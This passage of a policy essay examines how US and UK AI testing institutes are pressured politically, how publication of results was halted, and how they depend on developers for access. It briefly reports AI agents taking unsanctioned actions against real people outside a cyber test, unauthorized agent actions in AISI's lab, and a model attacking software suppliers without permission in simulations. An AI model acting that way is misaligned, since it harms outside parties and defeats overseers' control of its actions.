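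Murphy's order therefore protected the committee's old advice better than its ability to give new advice. Outside groups filled some of the gap, as in the EPA case. The American Academy of Pediatrics had published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025. Kennedy warned the same day that doctors who depart from the CDC's list would lose the protection that federal law gives them over vaccine injuries. Wheeler had no such threat to use against the air-quality specialists.

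### The jobs figures

Reporting measurements and leaving advice to others does not always protect evaluators from political pressure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, works almost exactly this way. On August 1, 2025, it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, saying without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers to hurt him.

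The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies for payroll data each month. Many answer late, so it revises each figure twice. The revision in August 2025 was unusually large, and the survey's response rate had been falling for years, so a review of the bureau's methods would have been reasonable. Trump instead fired the commissioner, which could not improve them. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out that commissioners don't see the figures until the staff have finished them.

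McEntarfer's four-year term ran to January 2028, and the Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. Neither fact protected her, because the law that sets the term also lets the president end it early.

The bureau's staff kept using the same method under an acting commissioner who came from the bureau, and the results were no more favorable to the president. In September the bureau reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a harsh critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination before the Senate voted. In January 2026 Trump chose one of the bureau's own economists instead.

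In this case, doing measurement work did not protect the bureau's head, but the results kept coming because permanent staff followed a fixed method. An AI testing institute can only partly copy this arrangement. The bureau has asked employers much the same question for decades, while an institute has to write new tests as models improve, and each new test gives someone an opening to ask for an easier one.

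### Three heads in seven months

The US AI Safety Institute was vulnerable to staff cuts because it was new. Federal employees are much easier to fire during their first year or two, and nearly all of the institute's staff were still in that period in early 2025. On Trump's first day in office, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing such employees. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* called this an existential threat to the institute. The office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute narrowly avoided large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

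Political pressure next affected the center's leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, by then called CAISI. It then replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of the change differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked Fall while Burns was still completing his paperwork, and that an official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. An Associated Press report published by ABC News also said he was hired and then fired within days.

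The administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. Governments usually address the reasonable worry that a former employee will favor his old company by keeping him out of decisions about it, but the department apparently did not offer Burns that option. Almost anyone qualified to run the center has worked for a developer or hopes to. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, came from OpenAI. If past employment can disqualify someone, and no written rule sets how recent or close the connection must be, officials can use it against candidates they dislike.

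Fall was a conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). That may be true, but in its April statement the department had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

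The department said it expected to name a successor within weeks. Nearly four months later it had not, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was still also serving as acting director. A vacancy weakens an institute without anyone having to fire a person or explain a decision. This one can last indefinitely, because the usual 210-day federal limit on acting officials applies only to posts that need Senate approval, and this post does not.

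### The line to the White House

In November 2026 ABC News reported that the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account is consistent with the October plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center around April, about when Burns lost the job, so the White House may have helped run it since then.

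Critics worry that officials could alter or mute test results to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened. But in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders can't easily check.

The White House cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for the October plan, but did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

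The argument about prominence is the better of the two. The center had its own department and formal independence, but little say over what happened to Mythos and Fable. Real decisions on AI now go through the White House. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A testing body with no connection to that group will probably learn about its decisions only when they become public.

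The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the center's budget, and the House proposed doubling it to $20 million in June, before anyone reported the new arrangement. AISI was already getting £66 million a year while it belonged to an ordinary department, so the extra £120 million the Treasury promised it about three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office is weak evidence that the move brought in more money.

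The most worrying detail in the report is that the center's reporting line is informal. With a formal line, the center's staff would know whose instructions to follow, and Congress would know whom to question. Under an informal one, an official can ask by phone for softer wording without leaving a record, and a tester who refuses has no rule to cite. If the center has to report to the White House, the president's staff should put their requests in writing and have the right to ask for tests and briefings, but not for changes to a finding.

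### New names and new scope

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025 and changed the institutes' work. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, explained the British change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that "security" better described the institute's focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling in other programs. He also widened its work in some respects, adding a team on criminal misuse and instructing the institute to test models from any country.

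The American explanation was more hostile to the earlier work. When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." The blog Hyperdimensional had examined that charge a few months earlier and found nothing in the institute's publications to justify it. The blog argued that the Biden administration had used "AI safety" to cover everything from bias to catastrophe, and that the institute was being blamed for topics it had barely touched.

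The staff's daily work seems to have changed less than the speeches suggest. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. A year later, Transformer's sources said the center was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

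The American center's third name, CAISSI, comes from the president's vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of September 29 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the name. The center's technical papers now use the term too. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guide to measuring "SI-Driven Uplift", the extra help that people get from AI. The wording does no harm to the science, but a foreign reader who sees the president's slogan in the title may trust the paper a little less.

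No legislature voted on any of these changes. Kyle announced his at a conference in Munich and told Parliament afterwards. Ministers can narrow or redirect an institute this easily because neither country has put its institute's duties into law. The American bills would do so for CAISSI.

### Which protections held

Mandate writers often propose two protections, both of which have been tested. The first is a rule that the president may remove an official only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Members of the NTSB have that protection, but Trump removed the vice chair in 2025 anyway. The second is a duty to explain a removal. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge ruled that September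 that he had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and fire them again.

Experts are more independent when an outside body chooses them. The National Academies appoint their own committees. In August 2025, as the EPA moved to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the Academies began a self-funded review of the evidence. They reported in September that the finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. No official could remove the panel, but the EPA still withdrew the finding in February 2026.

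| Protection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or staggered terms | Jobs commissioner and ACIP, 2025 | Failed at once, because the law allowed early removal |
| Removal only for cause | NTSB vice chair, 2025 | Trump removed him anyway |
| Notice and reasons to Congress | Inspectors general, 2025 | Trump gave neither, and the court did not reinstate them |
| Senate approval of a new head | Jobs commissioner, 2025 | The White House withdrew a contested nominee |
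| Duties in statute | Clean air committee, 2021 and 2025; ACIP, 2025–26 | The committees survived, but their members did not |
| Written qualifications | ACIP, 2026 | A judge suspended the appointments after nine months |
| Appointment by an outside body | National Academies, 2025 | The panel reported freely, and the EPA went ahead |
| Fixed method run by permanent staff | Jobs figures, 2025 | Unwelcome figures kept coming out |

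Protections meant to keep a particular person in a job failed fastest. Rules about who may fill the job did better because they still applied when the government needed to replace someone it had dismissed. Transformer argues that putting CAISI in statute would help insulate it from political influence. The EPA and ACIP cases suggest that a statute would protect CAISI's existence and duties, but not its director or the quality of its staff. Congress would also need to add written qualifications and a deadline for filling a vacancy.

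All of these tests except the 2021 dismissals at the EPA took place under Trump, who has gone further than his predecessors in removing officials, so they show how the protections work under heavy pressure. Under milder pressure, the embarrassment of ending a fixed term early may be enough to deter a minister. Britain also starts from a different position, because a 2010 law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition, with limited exceptions. AISI's directors have changed twice since 2025 without any public sign that a minister forced one out. But AISI has not yet published a finding that did a government much political damage, so its protections are largely untested.

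### Would a narrower technical mandate help?

Hyperdimensional makes the best case for a narrow mandate, arguing that opponents have fewer reasons to close an institute that measures catastrophic risks, has no regulatory powers and does not work on bias or misinformation. Later events partly support this. The American institute escaped the cuts of 2025, and both parties in Congress have backed it. AISI has gained money and staff since it dropped bias from its work.

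But the jobs bureau had a narrower mandate than any AI institute could have, and its commissioner still lost her job over one bad report. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Burns apparently ran into trouble because of his former employer, and limiting the center's subject matter would not have changed that. Security testing was contentious too, since the fiercest political fight over AI in 2026 was about what Mythos could do in a cyber attack, the kind of "demonstrable" risk the center is supposed to limit itself to.

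The American mandate is also broader than it sounds. The center no longer has to worry about accusations of bias, but it now studies foreign political influence in Chinese models and must resist foreign regulation of American companies. A later administration could call both tasks political, with some justification, and use them as a reason to replace the staff.

A narrow mandate probably lowers the risk that a government will abolish an institute over its general outlook. It does little to protect the staff when a particular result damages the government or a company with allies in it, and narrowing the mandate until no result could harm anyone's interests would leave the institute with no reason to exist. A ban on policy advice probably wouldn't help much either, since Erika McEntarfer gave none as head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and was still fired after a weak jobs report.

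Permanent staff are better protected if they write down their method before testing a model, including which abilities they will test, how many attempts they will allow and what score would count as a warning. The director can dispute the plan at that stage but cannot change it once results arrive. A new director or a White House official would then have to request any change in writing, and the staff who signed the plan would have a record of exactly what they refused.

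## Deciding who publishes test results, and when

Testers who sign their method in advance can stop an official from changing a result, but the official can still refuse to publish it. A mandate should therefore give a named person the power to publish results. The American center's six duties do not give anyone this power, and in June 2026 the White House took control of publication.

### What silence tells a reader

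Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show when hiding a bad result backfires.

Suppose a test gives each AI model a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the official who decides what to publish wants every model to look safe. He must publish the true score or say nothing, and readers know that the test took place. If he hides every score below 50, readers will assume that a hidden score is about 25, so he would do better to publish a 40. If he then hides only scores below 25, readers will assume about 12, so he would do better to publish a 20. The same reasoning applies to any cutoff above zero, so he ends up publishing every score except zero.

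Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that readers won't assume the worst about a missing result when they don't know whether there is anything to hide. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the government has tested 75 of 100 models. Readers know the number tested but not which models. The official publishes every score above 33 and hides the 25 below it. Readers see no score for 50 models. Half of those are untested and would score 50 on average, and the other half have hidden scores that average about 17, so the best guess for any of them is 33. The official has no reason to publish a 20, because readers will guess 33 if it stays hidden.

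If u is the share of models that nobody has tested, the official hides every score below 100 × √u / (1 + √u).

| Share of models untested | Official hides scores below | Share of silent cases with a hidden result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |

A little doubt is enough. If only one model in 25 is untested, the official can still hide the worst sixth of his results.

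Real readers are probably less suspicious of silence than the ones in the model. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran the game in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who saw a secret number could report it truthfully or say nothing, and they tended to hide low numbers. They benefited from doing so because many players on the other side were not suspicious enough when no number was reported.

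For years, medicine had a problem with selective publication. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals never published 22 and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals had no way to know that trials were missing, and would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

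### The June 2026 order and the halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The director of the NSA, the military's codebreaking and cyber agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before outside partners get it. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the order does not mention the testing center inside NIST.

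The instruction to stop publishing came separately from the order, and the public knows of it only through unnamed sources. According to the Wall Street Journal's June 9 report, as summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. They were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, so rivalry between offices may also have played a part.

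The security argument is strong for some material, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because publishing them would immediately help attackers. It is much weaker for scores. Five weeks after the reported instruction, CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The assessment included Mythos Preview's score on a benchmark for writing exploits (57%, against 21% for GLM-5.2). If officials could safely publish that score there, they could also have published it in a report about Mythos Preview.

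In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked them to let the center's research be published "to the extent possible." He supported the NSA's new role and argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that the center had publicly exposed flaws in Chinese models. Both evaluations he cited were of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the administration could have met much of his request without publishing anything about an American model.

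Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, but the wording is less clear. Agencies are to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate," and the next sentence gives the director "such a determination," which may mean only the decision about which models are covered. The order does not mention sharing assessments with the public, and such loose drafting leaves the power to publish with whoever claims it first.

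Officials then kept the testing rules secret as well. They finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor, and went over it with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized the decision. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much industry had influenced the framework.

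The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

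Some secrecy is compatible with outside checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes having research centers that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. That would make errors less likely, but it would not help a hospital or a foreign government that wants to know what the tests found.

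Outsiders often can't even tell which American models the government has tested. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the department removed the section of its website about them without explanation, Transformer reported. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore depends on the companies for this information, as when Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to a cyber model. Under these conditions, Dye's official can hide a bad result with little consequence.

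### What the center has published since June

In November ABC News carried the Associated Press report that the center "has stopped publishing its research." The center's own list of updates doesn't bear that out. NIST lists three assessments since the June instruction, all of Chinese models:

- GLM-5.2, which the center published on July 17;
- Kimi K3, from the company Moonshot AI, which it tested jointly with AISI and published on July 23;
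- GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14.

The center has also continued to publish on methods. It issued advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and on November 24 it released the draft guide described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The press accounts are right about American models, since the list has no assessment of one after the instruction, but it had none for a long time before that either. The most recent is a joint test with the British institute, apparently the one of OpenAI's o1 that AISI dates to December 2024, when Biden was still president. Between then and June 2026, whenever the center published an assessment of a particular company's models, the company was Chinese. So the instruction did not end a regular series of public reports on American models, though it may have stopped reports that the center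 was preparing and certainly made new ones less likely.

It is less clear why the center kept publishing reports on Chinese models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. That would explain the reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which are both open-weight. It doesn't fit Kimi K3 as well, because Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights when the assessment came out. Agencies also finished the framework after the center had published its first two reports. The simplest rule that fits the whole record is that the center may publish on Chinese models but not American ones, though no official has publicly stated such a rule.

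The headline finding of the Kimi K3 assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) is that the Chinese model is behind the most capable American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

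A hospital's head of security would read the same numbers differently, because four closed models already on public release had completed the whole simulated attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and started with the attacker already inside, so a real network would be harder to attack. Still, the hospital has more to fear from those four models than from Kimi K3, and the text does not name them. It also warns that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the reader can't tell whether those safeguards would have been any better at preventing such attempts.

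Nothing suggests that the center slanted its results on the Chinese models. It called GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model of its time and then reported that Kimi K3 was better at hacking, which a center producing propaganda would have been reluctant to do. But accurate reports can still mislead as a group when other results are withheld, as with the antidepressant trials. The center also has a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology, so foreign officials have good reason to assume that the missing American results are bad. That assumption is unfair to any American company whose model did well, and it will persist as long as that company's results stay unpublished along with everyone else's.

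### AISI names the models

The British record is more balanced. UK AISI has published separate evaluations of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its blog. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI publishes models' scores as well as their names. On its expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71%, Mythos Preview 69% and Opus 4.7 49%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated network attack later used to test Kimi K3 in two of ten attempts. Publishing these figures helps banks judge the threat without showing criminals how to attack them.

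Because AISI publishes results for both open and closed models, it can also compare them. In July it estimated that the leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate can help people decide how quickly to prepare for freely available attack tools.

AISI has published its own failures too. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI disclosed the incident, then described the security changes it had made and examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. An institute that reports its own accidents gives readers some reason to think that when it withholds results, it isn't doing so to protect itself.

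Outsiders still have to take unpublished government tests on trust. AISI tested Fable before release, for example, but its blog lists no separate evaluation of that model. AISI may have found little worth reporting, reported its findings only to Anthropic, or withheld them for security reasons. Without a list of completed tests, outsiders can't tell which.

### How statisticians fix the date

American statistical agencies have rules for handling a milder form of the same pressure. Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, which the White House budget office issued in 1985, covers the most important economic indicators, including the monthly jobs report. Agencies publish release dates and times in advance. The president's economic advisers may see a figure shortly before it comes out, but executive branch officials may not comment on it in public until an hour after its release. During that hour,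 only technical staff chosen by the agency may explain it. Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, from 2014, requires departments to let their statistical agencies decide which methods to use and when and how to release results.

An early comment on official statistics can do damage even if the statistics are correct. On June 1, 2018, President Trump, who had already seen the May jobs figures, posted 69 minutes before their release that he was looking forward to them. Traders correctly took that as a sign of good news. Trump suffered no penalty, and the rule against early comment mainly deters officials who care about being caught.

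The fixed date has held up better. When Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over a weak jobs report in August 2025, the report was already out. During the government shutdown that autumn, the bureau missed its October 3 release date for the September report, but it had collected the data before the shutdown and published the report on November 20. It never published an unemployment rate for October, because nobody had done the interviews. The public knew that the September report was late and that the October rate did not exist, a distinction that Dye's readers can't make.

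Neither directive applies to CAISSI, which isn't a statistical agency. An AI institute can't copy the calendar directly, because companies launch models when they are ready and often change the launch date, but it can set a publication date when it starts a test. The ban on early comment could apply unchanged. It would have required Lutnick to wait an hour after the DeepSeek results came out and to give his opinion of foreign AI separately from them.

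### A rule for publication

The rule should publish the existence of every test at once and hold back only the details that would help an attacker.

| What the institute publishes | When | Who may delay it |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered entry in a public register, with the subjects tested and a planned publication date | The day testing starts | Nobody |
| The names of the developer and the model | The same day if the model is on sale, otherwise launch day | Nobody |
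| Scores, comparisons and a description of the method | The planned date, at most 30 days after launch | The institute's director, once, with a published reason |
| Working attacks, prompts that defeat safeguards, steps toward a weapon, unfixed weaknesses | After a fix, or never, with a review every 90 days | A named security official, in writing |

Ministers may see the scores a day before release but may not comment until an hour after it. The institute can issue an urgent warning at any time.

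Numbering the register's entries helps readers notice when a result is missing. If entries 14 and 16 have published scores and entry 15 has none after its planned date, readers know that a result exists and that someone is withholding it. This moves them from Dye's situation, where they can't tell whether there is a result, to Milgrom's, where they know there is one and take silence as a sign that it is bad. The register also protects unreleased products by not naming a model until launch.

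Computer security has a close precedent. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In July 2025 it began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor, the vendor's name, the affected product and the date the 90 days end. The announcement includes no technical details that would help an attacker.

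One objection is that withholding a result could itself help an attacker. If the security official withholds scores only when they are alarming, criminals can infer from a missing score which model to try. The official should therefore withhold the same kinds of detail for every model, harmless or not, so that a missing score doesn't identify the most dangerous one. For biological weapons, where even a precise score may reveal too much, the institute could report every model in the same few broad bands. Readers would learn less as a result.

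Governments will also break the rule sometimes, and experience with drug trials suggests that a register helps when they do. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of most drug trials to register them and post the results, normally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they checked had met the deadline. Because of the register, outsiders could calculate that rate, name the sponsors and press the regulator to act, which they could not have done before.

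In the United States, the rule would need an act of Congress, because a president who can classify a test process by order can also classify the list of tests. Developers who hand over models voluntarily may also demand a say in what the institute publishes. If a register had been in place in June 2026, the instruction to stop publishing would have left a growing list of overdue entries for American models, and Budd could have asked about each one.

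## Managing dependence on the companies being tested

A developer that dislikes what a government institute publishes or recommends can refuse to share its next model, because neither AISI nor its American counterpart has a legal right to test it. Staff who urge regulation may therefore lose access to models they need, and fear of this may lead them to soften their advice.

A company can influence an evaluator's advice without threatening anybody. Suppose AISI's director thinks that recommending a delay has a 10% chance of persuading the minister and a 5% chance of making the company withhold its next ten models from the institute. The expected loss is half a test, so the recommendation is worth making only if the delay would do more good than five tests. A legal right to test the models would remove that risk.

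### What the agreements cover

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet done so. That same month, AISI announced that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release, and to give the companies feedback on safety.

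Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer controls most of what determines the quality of a test. It chooses which version to hand over and when, whether testers can switch off the safeguards, and how much to disclose about the model's training. A developer that sends a model four days before launch has complied, but the testers will learn much less than they would in four weeks.

Companies may also want control over what an evaluator's report says. When the nonprofit evaluator METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR is a private body, so its terms may be very different from a government's. But outsiders can't check whether either government's institute has accepted similar terms without seeing its full agreements with the companies.

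Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements with the American center and its British counterpart. Microsoft and the American center will develop test methods together, including shared datasets and procedures, while the British work covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. The announcement does not specify who decides what to publish or how either side can withdraw. Microsoft will also help design methods that the center could use on Microsoft's own models. Involving developers is sensible up to a point because they know a lot about testing, but someone in government needs to be able to choose a test that the company would rather not face.

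### Seventeen days without access

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

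Three weeks later, on September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to reports described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before sharing them with partners.

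The administration was already moving this way in July, when Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) described it as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration dropped the request about AISI in October, 17 days after the first press report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), AISI then resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

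A foreign government, not an offended company, caused the worst interruption on record, so AISI would have lost access to the models however tactfully it had treated the companies.

### Whether the advice has softened

Nobody has published evidence that AISI or its American counterpart weakened a finding or a recommendation to keep a company's cooperation. There is also no good evidence that a company withdrew a model to punish criticism. AISI had caught Anthropic's agents taking unauthorized actions in its laboratory in August, so the timing of Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos 5.1 might suggest retaliation. But AISI had caught OpenAI's agents too, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time.

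The government's reaction to Mythos 5.1 was mild. The Next Web quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". But the spokesperson was speaking for the department, and departments avoid public quarrels with companies for many reasons. AISI's directors were blunter about current safety techniques in their November letter to Burnham, even though AISI had regained access only seven weeks earlier and had no legal right to it.

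The letter is only partly reassuring, because it criticized the whole field and named no company to restrict. Criticism that applies to every developer gives none of them much reason to single out AISI. Advising that one company's launch be stopped would be harder, and AISI has never publicly done so. Fear of losing access would explain that, but so would a mandate that leaves unclear whether staff may make recommendations, or a belief that no launch had yet needed to be stopped.

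Softening a report to keep a company's cooperation would also be hard to detect, since it would mostly consist of using milder words and not proposing certain tests. An institute could look for it by keeping every draft and having an auditor compare the versions from before and after the company commented. The auditor could also check whether the same staff write more harshly about open-weight models, which they can download without anyone's permission.

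### Why Britain has not legislated

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become a regulator, says the government, responding to a 2025 plan for AI growth, also promised to make AISI a statutory body. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

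When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", and she did not mention the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Her argument works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, where the regulator knows the users and the harm. It doesn't help with a model that could teach someone to attack a power company, because no regulator oversees that person.

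A second argument against an access power is that Britain can't solve the problem alone. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island", though he also promised to legislate wherever necessary. Open-weight models are a poor reason to refuse an access power, because AISI can already test them and needs the power for closed models.

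The strongest argument against legislating now is that the science is young. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether to create a regulator for frontier AI soon or, because safety standards are still at an early stage, to wait for a later bill and perhaps give ministers interim powers. That is a fair objection to writing technical standards into law, but a right to examine a model needs no agreed safety standard and would help the government develop one.

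*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Four days later, Narayan announced changes to the cyber security bill that concerned serious incidents and near misses but included no power over model access. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory access as the second of its ten gaps. It warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The four guardrails Burnham announced twelve days later did not include a power to require access. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) noted the next day that the government was still not committing to new laws.

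In a September letter to the Senate, American advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argued that voluntary transparency is limited to what the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

An access law would have limits. The House of Commons committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could still make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but that would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic first offered only to American organizations. And if the British government ordered a company to hand over a model and the US government asked it not to, the company would probably do as the US government asked.

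### Aduhelm: a regulator with full powers

A legal right of access also doesn't stop testers from getting too close to the company. Drug makers must give the FDA their data before they can sell a new drug, a power AISI lacks over developers, but the FDA still got too close to the maker of an Alzheimer's drug.

Biogen's aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company stopped two nearly identical trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When more data were included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

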